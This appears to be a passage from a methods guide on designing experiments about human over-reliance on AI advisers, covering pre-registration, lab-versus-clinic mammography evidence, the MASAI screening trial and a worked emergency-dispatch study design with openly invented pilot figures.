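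Randomising by case can also exaggerate the effect of showing the scores all the time. This happens if judges have a limited capacity to act on "high risk" warnings and pay less attention as warnings accumulate. In a third model, judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes. Shuffling the order of the cases is a common test for such influences, but it may not detect them because it leaves the share of cases with a score unchanged.

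Raji and Liu proved these results for their models and then simulated them with the Dane County data. The choice of randomisation changed the estimated effect by a factor of up to ten for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. They assumed rather than observed how judges respond to earlier cases, so the size of the bias in real courts is unknown. Still, a researcher who wants to know what happens when an adviser is always present should randomise people, even though this requires more people than randomising cases.

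### Pre-registration and the 0.005 threshold

A researcher comparing screens A and B could declare either one the winner by choosing a measure after seeing the results. More choices make a false finding more likely. If neither screen makes any difference and she runs eight independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one looks significant is 34%. Reliance measures overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but she could raise it by trying different rules for excluding participants.

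Pre-registration limits this freedom. The researcher publishes a dated plan before collecting data and later reports any departures from it. In their 33 guidelines, Kelly and colleagues require researchers to name one primary outcome in advance, along with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They also ask researchers to analyse everyone as originally assigned, give effects in their original units with confidence intervals, check whether reasonable changes to the analysis alter the conclusion, and share data and code. They cite evidence that 74% of reanalyses in the social and behavioural sciences reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate.

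The 0.005 threshold is likely to be the most controversial guideline. Kelly and colleagues justify it by citing the influence of early findings, the number of choices open to researchers and the high stakes of deploying AI. They would relax it for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also prefer to describe evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of as significant or not.

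But a threshold of 0.005 also makes real effects easier to miss. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, and needs roughly 70% more participants to get back to 80%. Researchers may be able to recruit that many more online workers, but not that many more radiologists. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines are demanding for small teams, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

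Suppose researchers test 100 ideas for improving an adviser, of which 10 work. At a significance threshold of 0.05, with an 80% chance of detecting each real effect, they find 8 that work and 4 or 5 that don't. At 0.005, with the same number of participants, they find 5 that work and usually none that don't. The stricter threshold gives a much more reliable list but loses three useful ideas.

The better threshold therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A claim that AI advice makes doctors worse at their jobs could influence policy for years, so a threshold of 0.005 is sensible. A company choosing between two equally cheap screen layouts can pick the one with the better estimate, whatever the p-value. No threshold corrects bias from uneven dropout or from a measure that doesn't capture what the researcher cares about.

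### Predicting combinations that nobody has tested

An organisation can combine people and AI in many ways, such as showing the AI's confidence as a number or a coloured light, or letting the AI decide some cases alone. Testing every version would take too many experiments. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to predict the results of different versions from one experiment.

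The method depends on a function V(x), which is the probability that a person gives the right answer after the AI reports a probability of x. The AI's probabilities have to be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. V is called a "sufficient statistic" because the method needs no other information about how people think, what they know or how hard they try. It works in three steps:

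1. Show people the AI's probability on many cases and record how often they are right at each value of x.
2. Find out how often the AI produces each value.
3. For any proposed design, use V(x) for the cases that people would decide and the AI's own accuracy for the rest, then average over all cases. If the design hides the exact probability and shows only an average for a group of cases, use V at that average.

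Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 Americans each judge whether 30 statements were true, showing them the language model GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement added information. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The best design was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and leave the rest to people.

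The researchers then tested five designs on 2,000 new participants:

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
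| People decide everything without help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the actual result, and the predicted ranking of the designs was almost correct. The third row repeats the design of the first experiment, so it tests whether people behaved the same way again more than whether the method works. But small errors in two predictions can add up when a researcher compares them. For example, the method predicted that showing people the AI's probability would raise accuracy by 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5.

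A likely reason is that the method's main assumption, that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, doesn't quite hold. Under this assumption, a reported 70% should have the same effect whether the AI rated every such case at 70% or rated half of them at 50% and half at 90%. This can fail if cases that are easy for the AI are also easy for people, which seems to have happened here. People without help did better than the method predicted because they could recognise many of the easy statements themselves.

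The study also gave participants most of the information Hullman and colleagues ask for, including the share of true statements, the meaning of the AI's probabilities and how their pay was determined, so the researchers could investigate why people made too little use of the AI. They found that participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. Researchers can't tell from a low RAIR whether people distrust the AI or are overconfident, because both lead people to keep their first answers.

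V can also keep a study useful after newer AI models replace the one it tested. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers combined their 2024 measurements of people with the probabilities of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated that the best way of combining people with the new model would be only negligibly better than letting the model decide everything. This assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

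The method has so far worked in a test on one task with online participants, but V would have to be measured again for doctors or loan officers. It also doesn't cover advisers that argue for their recommendations in conversation, or designs in which people answer first and the system then combines their answer with the AI's.

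## Judging whether the results carry over to real work

An experiment differs from a workplace in more ways than anyone could test. None of List's four designs avoids the problem, since even a natural field experiment describes one workplace at one time. Papers usually deal with this in a list of limitations, but most items on such a list would leave the conclusion standing. A researcher can find the ones that wouldn't by taking these steps:

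1. Write the result as a comparison, such as "screen B leads to fewer errors than screen A", and name the workplace where it should hold.
2. List how the study differs from that workplace in its people, cases, adviser, working conditions and consequences.
3. For each difference, say whether it would raise or lower errors, and whether it would do so equally with both screens. Something that adds five points to both leaves the comparison unchanged.
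4. Work out how large the unequal effects would have to be to reverse the result.
5. Test the ones that could plausibly be that large.

Sometimes the fourth step takes only arithmetic, with no further testing. Suppose that, on yes-or-no cases, people using screen B follow wrong advice 10 percentage points less often than people using screen A, but reject right advice 3 points more often. The study's adviser was wrong on 30% of cases, so in 1,000 cases screen B prevents 30 errors and causes 21. If the adviser at work is wrong on 10% of cases, and people respond exactly as they did in the study, screen B prevents 10 errors and causes 27. It causes more errors than it prevents whenever the adviser is wrong on fewer than about 23% of cases. Researchers should do this calculation if they made the study's adviser wrong more often than the real one so that they could observe enough errors.

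### The same mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

The most direct evidence comes from people who made the same decision in a study and in practice. Several breast screening studies make this comparison, but they mostly involve radiologists working without modern AI, and their results conflict on which setting leads to better performance.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with some that were new to them. They made better decisions about which women to recall for further tests in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and their performance in the clinic also varied less from one radiologist to another. A laboratory study would have underestimated their clinical performance and exaggerated the differences between them.

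Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in a laboratory session. Over nine months, they gave 100 old cases made-up names, half of the cases with cancer, and added them to the normal work of 14 radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

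Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, also found somewhat better performance under test conditions, among ten expert readers in Australia. They suggest that radiologists in earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had computer aids or extra images there that the laboratory lacked. When readers had the same information in both places, their test readings agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When other readers read one set of cases twice in the laboratory, their two readings agreed at 0.77. Much of the apparent gap between study and practice was therefore readers' ordinary inconsistency.

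The choice of cases also tilted the comparison in favour of the test conditions. For each reader, Soh and colleagues aimed to include ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed. This fixed clinical sensitivity, the share of cancers found, at about 50%. A reader who normally catches most cancers would probably beat that figure on a second reading in any setting.

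Test-set results may be a poor guide to which radiologists perform better in practice, as well as to how well they perform. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, compared 83 radiologists' rankings on test sets with their rankings in practice. The correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. Neither was clearly above zero. The correlation for sensitivity was higher, at 0.46, on test sets whose cancers were harder to see and numbered 15 instead of 30 among about 110 mammograms.

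Some of this weakness is noise, because the radiologists whose clinical sensitivity the researchers could calculate had seen an average of only 26 cancers each. With so few cases, someone who truly finds 87% of cancers could easily have scored anywhere from 74% to 100%. But whether radiologists did better in the laboratory or the clinic also varied with the information and cases that researchers supplied, so no standard correction can convert one figure into the other.

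### When the target is rare

Evans and colleagues attribute their result mainly to the rarity of cancer in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had it, compared with half of the laboratory cases. People who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 1 in 2 images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

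In Evans and colleagues' study, cancers were rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory, so the change of setting could explain part of the gap between the two results. Evans and colleagues doubt that it does, because people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. Separating the effect of rarity from the effect of setting would have required thousands of healthy cases in the laboratory, or so many cancers in the clinic that the radiologists would have noticed.

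In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells and missed 51% of the cancerous ones when these made up a tenth of the total. They then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The researchers kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% but varied the share among the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Nobody had an AI adviser, but the experiment shows that the mix of cases people learn from can change their error rate even if the work stays the same.

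Other evidence is less clear. *Systematic review: Bias in imaging studies* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) found only three studies that varied how common a disease was. In one, raising the share of abnormal cases from 20% to 60% increased sensitivity from 60% to 75%. The other two, which seem to describe the same 14 observers, found no significant change in accuracy when prevalence varied between 2% and 28%.

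The rarity of targets may also change how much harm bad advice does. Kunar cites an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which wrong prompts from a computer aid were more damaging when targets were rare. A study in which half the cases are positive could therefore understate how much people over-rely on an adviser that misses targets.

A researcher can check this by running the experiment with, say, 50% and 10% positive cases and seeing whether the difference between her two screens changes. She probably can't go as low as 1%, because a participant would have to judge 2,000 cases to see 20 positive ones.

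In a workplace, a researcher could adapt Evans and colleagues' method by inserting old cases with wrong AI advice into the normal workload. No patient would be waiting for the results, which avoids the main ethical objection to planting bad advice in a hospital. The researcher would have to keep the inserted cases out of official records, as Evans and colleagues did. Each case would also take a little time from real patients, so only a few could be inserted and the data would come in slowly. In Evans and colleagues' study, each radiologist saw only seven or eight in nine months.

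### Reader studies and the screening trials

In a reader study, radiologists judge a fixed set of past cases with and without an aid. Kunar points out that older computer aids for mammography did well in tests on case sets with many cancers but helped little in clinics, even though hospitals were spending an estimated $400 million a year on them.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 reader studies of newer AI. On average, about half of the patients in such studies had cancer. We can compare the pooled results with those of MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026).

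| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in reader studies | 67% | 79% |
| Sensitivity in MASAI | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity in reader studies | 82% | 87% |
| Specificity in MASAI | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity rose in both the reader studies and the trial, but by about half as much in the trial, and specificity improved only in the reader studies. The trial is only a rough check on the reader studies, because it used mammograms and they used chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans.

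The two situations differ greatly in specificity. If a screening programme tested 1,000 women, eight of whom had cancer, a specificity of 87% would mean about 129 false alarms for six cancers found. At 98.5%, there would be about 15 false alarms. Radiologists in a screening programme have to be far more reluctant to raise an alarm than the readers in those studies were.

The comparison group differed too. Reader studies generally compare one radiologist with and without AI, whereas two radiologists read every mammogram in MASAI's control group. If two radiologists each find 67% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 89%. If AI raises each to 79%, together they will find 96%. AI therefore adds 12 points for a radiologist working alone but less than 7 for a pair. Real pairs often miss the same cancers, so these figures are only illustrative, but an adviser usually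 has less to contribute when a colleague already checks the same work.

MASAI also tested more than advice. Lund University explains that the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and that the AI marked suspicious areas for them. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the marks. But it shows what happens when a screening programme adopts the whole arrangement, including a 44% cut in readings, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

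The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't catch and that are found before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more and succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. They did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, so the headline of ICT&health's article goes too far. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

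We estimate from the published rates that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, with about 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively. Screening with AI therefore found about 80 more cancers, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused any trouble. A reader study can't show this, because every known cancer that a radiologist finds counts as a success.

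When AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* covered the Swedish results, no other randomised trial of AI-supported screening had reported any. A larger trial, EDITH, is now recruiting in Britain, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. EDITH will help to show whether the Swedish results hold in another health system.

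### Months of use, busy days and other people

People learn different things about an adviser in an hour than they do in a year. Suppose a clerk handles 20 cases a day with an adviser that is wrong once in a hundred cases, and she finds out about only half of its mistakes. She will learn of one mistake every ten working days, while a participant in a typical experiment may see eight mistakes in an hour. Over time the clerk might stop checking the advice, or she might learn which cases the adviser tends to get wrong, so experience could make her worse or better at catching its mistakes.

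The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people's early interactions with a system strongly shaped their later behaviour. If so, a short study can capture much of what shapes later use. But Paskov and colleagues list users' changing skill as a threat to external validity, because people get better at using AI while the AI also changes. An employer can test the effect of experience by introducing the adviser to staff in random order, then comparing how newcomers and people who have had it for six months handle the same inserted cases.

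Long sessions also change behaviour. *Retrospective review of the drop in observer detection performance*, which reanalysed six radiology studies, reports that readers spent 9 to 23% less time per case as a session went on. In the sessions with 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans, they also found fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms towards the end. Sessions with 27 or 50 mammograms showed no such change. An adviser that flags possible abnormalities could therefore be more useful at the end of a shift than in a short experiment, unless tired people also stop checking its flags.

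The effects of interruptions are harder to predict. Boone and colleagues describe a clinic where five radiologists switched to reading mammograms in intensive batches. The share of women they recalled fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, and they found cancers at about the same rate. Nobody randomised the change, so something else may have caused the drop in recalls. A researcher could have half of the participants start the study cases after two hours of similar work, or interrupt half of them with messages that need a reply. She should do this with both versions of the screen to see whether the difference between them changes.

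Supervisors can make people more careful or less independent. A radiologist whose manager reviews every missed cancer has a reason to check the AI's "all clear". If her manager instead asks her to justify each disagreement with the AI, she has a reason to accept its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance on automated systems seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. A study of accountability should therefore use the same rule that people will work under. Telling participants only that someone will "review" their answers leaves them to guess what the reviewer wants.

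People at work can also choose not to consult an adviser. Kunar had 20 adults without medical training search mammograms for cancers that appeared in a tenth of the images. When they could choose whether to see the computer's prompts, they looked at them on only 34% of trials. If prompts prevented 9 misses per 100 cancers when people always saw them, they would prevent only 3 when people opened them on a random third of cases. The loss would be smaller if people opened them on the cases they found hardest. Making the advice optional is unlikely to turn a helpful adviser into a harmful one, but it can make the adviser too expensive for the benefit it provides.

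### Risk scores in court

The same procedure works outside medicine. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial release, online workers predicted defendants' behaviour slightly better when they made their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's. A court might take this as a reason to have judges record their own estimate first.

| Difference between the experiment and a court | Probable effect on the advantage of estimating first | How to test it |
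|---|---|---|
| Workers estimated a risk, while a judge decides whether to release someone and on what terms | Shrinks it, since many slightly better estimates would change no decision | Ask judges for both an estimate and a decision on past cases |
| A judge hears from lawyers and often from the defendant | Could reverse it, if judges hold on to a view formed in the hearing | Give half of the judges recordings of the hearings |
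| The public may blame a judge when someone she released commits a crime | Could reverse it, if a cautious first estimate makes her ignore a correct "low risk" score | Tell half of the judges that a named review panel will see their decisions |
| Workers judged 40 cases, while a judge may see scores for years | Unknown | Randomise judges, not cases, and follow them for months |

The advantage is only 0.008 on a scale that runs up to 1, so a small change could reverse it. The court should not change its procedure on this evidence alone, though it would have good reason to try the tests that use past cases.

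In those past cases, researchers know whether a defendant broke the terms of release only if a judge released him. Any experiment that scores predictions against outcomes therefore leaves out the people whom judges considered too dangerous to release, even though future judges will have to decide about people like them. A judge also can't see all her own mistakes, because she hears about people she released who committed crimes but never finds out which of those she detained would have stayed out of trouble.

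A trial in a working court removes most of the differences in the table, but its results may still not predict how the court will behave later. Raji and Liu's analysis of the Dane County trial suggests that judges who see scores for half of their cases may respond differently once they see them for all.

### Direction and size

Even if a process works identically in two places, its effect can differ in size. For example, an adviser might let radiologists catch half of the cancers they would otherwise miss. With Evans and colleagues' miss rates, it would cut misses from 12% to 6% in the laboratory, a benefit of 6 percentage points, and from 30% to 15% in the clinic, a benefit of 15. Researchers who expect a proportional effect like this should report the proportion and the starting miss rate.

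The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over, but it can change. It can reverse when the effect combines a benefit and a harm, as with screen B, because a different mix of cases can change which is larger. It can also change when people use the same information differently. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, heatmaps led factory workers to overrule more of the AI's wrong predictions but led radiologists to overrule slightly fewer.

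Confidence intervals normally leave out uncertainty about whether a result holds in other settings. List cites an analysis of 86 meta-scientific studies by Holzmeister and colleagues, in which allowing for differences in population, design and analysis roughly doubled the width of confidence intervals. If a study finds that a new screen reduces over-reliance by 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17, doubling the width gives −4 to 24. The study is good evidence that the screen helped its participants, but in another setting the screen might have no effect or slightly increase over-reliance. Doubling is an average from other fields, so it is best used as a rough check.

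A company choosing between two equally cheap screens only needs to know which one works better. A hospital deciding whether an adviser is worth its price also needs to know how much the adviser helps, and it should measure that with its own staff.

### When a study need not resemble a workplace

Many experimenters would object that asking whether results carry over to real work misunderstands the purpose of laboratory experiments. To find out whether people cling to an answer because they have committed to it, they would say, an experimenter needs cases that people can judge, a first answer that some people commit to and others don't, and advice that contradicts it. Patients and deadlines would only get in the way. List supports a version of this view, arguing that laboratory and field experiments estimate different quantities, so a gap between their results doesn't mean that either is wrong.

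The strongest evidence for this objection comes from research on rare targets. Laboratory volunteers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and a theory of how people search predicted that experts would too. Evans and colleagues then found that radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in their normal work, where cancers are rare, than in a session with many cancers. Kunar defends her use of untrained participants on the same grounds, since novices and experts seem to share the mental processes behind visual search.

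The objection holds if the claim is about how a process works and the experiment contains everything the process needs according to the theory. If a general theory fails under those conditions, the failure counts against the theory, however artificial the conditions are. The objection also holds for claims that something can happen. For example, one convincing laboratory demonstration that an explanation can make people accept wrong advice is enough to show that explanations are not always safe.

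An experiment can show that a process exists without showing how often it will occur in real work. Kahn and colleagues observed people giving up right answers in both of their samples, but on trials with wrong advice, the public did so about twice as often as the cadets. An army could not have predicted the rate from knowing only that people do this. A workplace may also have something that cancels the effect, such as a colleague who catches the errors. And an artificial task may fail to set off the process at all, as when people study an explanation in order to predict an AI's answer but skim it when making a decision.

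Researchers often move from claims about a process to claims about a real workplace in the same paper. For example, the introduction is about hospitals, the experiment tests a process, and the conclusion gives advice to hospitals. The experiment may be a good test of the process without evidence about how it differs from hospital work, but the advice needs that evidence.

### Wording the claim

Kelly and colleagues want every study to say which people, tasks and settings its findings should apply to. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment with the alien clinic shows how much this changes a conclusion. This version is too broad:

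> Time pressure makes people over-rely on AI, so hospitals should not use AI advisers in emergencies.

The recommendation generalizes from online participants to people at large and from a visible countdown to all time pressure, and it applies the result to hospitals without any evidence from them. It also doesn't fit the experiment's own data, because hurried participants scored much higher with advice than without it (0.74 against 0.51).

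The experiment does support this:

Online participants treated imaginary patients for 20 minutes, with an AI's advice on the screen from the start. Those who could see countdown timers followed 59% of its bad recommendations, compared with 41% for those who could not. Timers may also increase over-reliance among trained staff who use a similar screen, but we have not tested this and cannot say how large the effect would be.

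## A complete design worked through with numbers

This study tests whether emergency dispatchers follow wrong AI advice less often if they record their own answer before seeing the advice. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies published since 2021, only two of them randomised trials. Both trials compared dispatchers with and without advice, so neither shows when the advice should appear. All figures for this study, including the pilot results, are invented. Figures from published research are cited.

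### The task

A suitable decision comes from one of those trials, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026). Swedish dispatchers chose which of several waiting patients should get the next free ambulance. The right choice was the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst when the crew arrived. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with a recommendation from a risk model and 62.5% without one. Picking at random would have been right in 55.7%.

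Participants decide which of two patients should get the only ambulance, a task that is easy to explain and has a right answer. The study uses invented patients because, if trained dispatchers did little better than chance on real ones, online participants would be guessing, and following the adviser would be sensible. Participants see a short summary of each patient and a card that gives points for signs such as laboured breathing or confusion. The patient with more points should get the ambulance. In the pilot, people without an adviser choose correctly 80% of the time.

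Because people choose correctly 80% of the time without advice and have only two patients to choose from, they will match the adviser on 20% of the cases with wrong advice even if they ignore it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, has the same feature because it counts every wrong answer as over-reliance when the AI was wrong. Even its group without AI suggestions therefore has an over-reliance rate.

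The dispatch study assumes that people follow 40% of wrong advice when they see it with the case, and 30% when they see it after giving their own first answer. They would get 20% of these cases wrong anyway, so the wrong advice adds 20 percentage points of error in the first condition and 10 in the second. For the assumption to hold, answering first would have to halve the harm done by wrong advice.

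That effect is large but not implausible. Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs, one of which asked people for a first answer before showing them the advice. Together, the designs cut over-reliance by 16 points when people picked an ingredient to replace. For the whole decision, which included choosing a substitute, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could have been chance. In the alien clinic, the gap between immediate advice and a first answer was 15 points with timers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, also found that wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before judging. But in their first experiment each person saw only one wrong assessment, and with about 75 people per group they could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more.

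### The time limit

Published dispatch times vary with the emergency and the country. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports a median of 88 seconds before dispatchers sent an ambulance to a cardiac arrest. In Norway, the median was about two minutes for acute calls and just over four for urgent ones, according to *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*. *Comparison of dispatching after motor vehicle accidents* reports an average dispatch time of 1 minute 44 seconds after road accidents in Essen, Germany.

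NFPA Journal (2023) reports that US centres following the National Fire Protection Association's standard took an average of 78 seconds to process a call. The association's target is to process 90% of calls for the most urgent events within 60 seconds, though FireRescue1 notes that this is a consensus standard.

These times include talking to the caller, so none of them can serve directly as the limit, but they give a rough idea of the pressure. A dispatcher who normally takes 78 to 88 seconds and has to finish in 60 has 68% to 77% of her usual time. Participants in the study get about 70% of theirs.

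In an untimed pilot, people take a median of 36 seconds to make a first choice and another 14 to consider the advice, or 50 in all. The time limit is 70 per cent of that, or 35 seconds, with 25 for the first choice and 10 for the final one. People who see the advice with the case take a median of 42 seconds, so a 35-second limit puts them under slightly less pressure than those who choose first. Giving both groups the same total time is still better here, because a dispatch centre that started asking staff for a first answer would have to fit it into the time it already has.

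The time limit doesn't reproduce one effect of haste. Norwegian dispatchers interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* said that a high workload made them cut calls short, so they learned less about the patient. Participants who read a finished summary can't lose information this way.

### The two groups and the session

In the "advice with the case" group, the two patients and the recommendation appear together, and the participant has 35 seconds to send the ambulance. In the "first answer" group, the participant has up to 25 seconds to record a first choice. The advice then appears, even if she hasn't recorded one, and she has the rest of the 35 seconds to decide.

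In both groups, the final answer locks when the ambulance leaves. If nobody sends it, the case counts as a wrong dispatch but not as following the advice. A new pair of patients appears every 40 seconds however quickly the participant answers, so copying the adviser doesn't end the session sooner.

The session takes about 50 minutes:

1. Participants consent, agree not to use other AI, pass a video check and read a tutorial with a worked example.
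2. They judge ten practice cases without advice or a timer and see the right answers. The pass mark is seven. Someone who is right 80% of the time passes with a probability of 88%, and someone guessing with a probability of 17%.
3. They take a short quiz, with a second attempt if they need one. It asks whether they can recall an ambulance once they have sent it, a rule that applies to both groups.
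4. The software randomly assigns those who pass to a group.
5. They practise on five cases with their own group's screen and timer. The adviser is wrong on one of them. Nobody is excluded at this stage.
6. They judge 40 cases without feedback.
7. They explain how they decided when to follow the advice, say whether they believed it came from an AI, and read a full debriefing.

Each person stays in one group, because switching the order of advice from case to case could bias the comparison. Wang and Baiocchi show that switching assistance on and off can cause this kind of bias.

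The simulated adviser is right on 32 of the 40 cases, and participants know that it is right about 80% of the time. The session has five versions, and the adviser's eight errors fall on different cases in each.

Base pay is $10, plus 25 cents for each correct dispatch. Copying every recommendation earns a bonus of $8.00. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone, makes errors unrelated to the adviser's and always resolves disagreements correctly would earn a bonus of about $9.60, so careful work pays slightly better than copying.

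### How many people

The main outcome is the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, which the researcher can calculate for both groups. If every trial were independent, the number of wrong-advice trials needed in each group would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / (0.40 − 0.30)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The other terms are the variances of the two expected rates and the square of the difference between those rates.

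Each person supplies eight wrong-advice trials, and trials from the same person are not independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's trials, the required number of trials is multiplied by 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. The study needs 353 × 2.4, or about 847, wrong-advice trials per group. At eight trials per person, that is 106 people per group and 212 in all. If 20% fail the screening, the researcher has to recruit 265 people.

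That leaves no margin for people who quit after assignment. If 5% do, she needs about 280 recruits.

A more accurate adviser makes fewer mistakes to study, so the number of people rises:

| Wrong recommendations in 40 cases | Adviser's accuracy | Multiplier | People per group | Recruited in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 1.0 | 353 | 883 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.2 | 212 | 530 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.6 | 141 | 353 |
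| 8 | 80% | 2.4 | 106 | 265 |
| 12 | 70% | 3.2 | 94 | 235 |
| 16 | 60% | 4.0 | 88 | 221 |

Cutting the errors each person sees from eight to two doubles the sample needed, but raising them to 16 saves only 18 people per group. However many errors each person saw, the study would need at least 71 people per group. Hemming and Taljaard (2023) make the same point in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*. In trials that randomise whole clusters, such as hospitals, adding clusters increases power faster than making each one larger. Here each person is a cluster. The table's figures are also based on people following 40% and 30% of wrong advice whatever the adviser's accuracy, which is unlikely at the extremes.

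The correlation is the least certain number in the calculation. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, but its clusters are groups of students, and one person's answers are probably more alike than those of 20 classmates. With a correlation of 0.3, the study needs 137 people per group. Hemming and Taljaard recommend trying several values like this. They also warn that for yes-or-no outcomes the correlation has to be on the scale of proportions, so a figure from a logistic model can't be used.

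The effect size matters even more. If a first answer reduced over-reliance from 40% to 35%, detecting that difference would take about 440 people per group. Detecting the 10-point difference at the stricter 0.005 threshold would take 180 per group.

A sample-size program may report the number per group or in total, so this is also worth checking. Spangler and colleagues planned for 1,500 situations to detect a rise from 65.3% to 70.3% with 80% power. The formula above gives about 1,370 per group, so 1,500 in total would have had only about 55% power. They stopped at 1,245 and obtained a p-value of 0.047. They acknowledge that whether the result is significant could depend on the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs.

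### Warning signs in the pilot

After setting the limit, the researcher runs a second pilot with 20 new people in each group. The thresholds below are invented, but she should write down her own before looking at the data.

| What the pilot shows | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of cases end without a dispatch | Too much to read in 35 seconds | Shorten the summaries, then lengthen the limit for both groups if necessary |
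| Practice accuracy is close to 50% | People don't understand the points card, or the patients are too alike | Rewrite the tutorial and widen the gap in points |
| Unaided accuracy is above 95% | The cases are too easy for advice to matter | Narrow the gap in points |
| More than 95% of final choices match the adviser, where about 80% would be expected | People can't check the advice in time, or checking isn't worth the effort | Make the decisive signs easier to find, then raise the bonus |
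| People almost never switch to the adviser's choice | They don't believe in the adviser, or its errors look absurd | Read their closing comments and replace the least plausible errors |
| First choices are much less accurate than practice answers | People click anything to reach the advice | Hold the advice back until the 25 seconds are up |
| Individual over-reliance rates have a standard deviation above 30 points | The correlation between trials is higher than 0.2 | Plan for a correlation of at least 0.3 |

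A correlation of 0.2 implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, and 0.3 implies about 30. A pilot with 40 people can't reliably distinguish the two correlations, so the researcher should plan for 0.3 if money allows.

She shouldn't use the pilot to estimate the effect of a first answer. With 20 people per group, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. If the pilot happened to show a 20-point difference, she would be tempted to recruit far too few people. After any substantial fix, she needs another small pilot, because fixing one problem can cause another. For example, easier cases will reduce missed deadlines but may leave the adviser with nothing to contribute.

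### Analysis and report

The researcher registers the plan before collecting the main data. She calculates each person's over-reliance rate and compares the two group averages. She counts everyone who finished as a member of the group the software assigned them to. As a check, she fits a logistic model that accounts for repeated trials by the same person. Cohen and colleagues used such a model for 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI.

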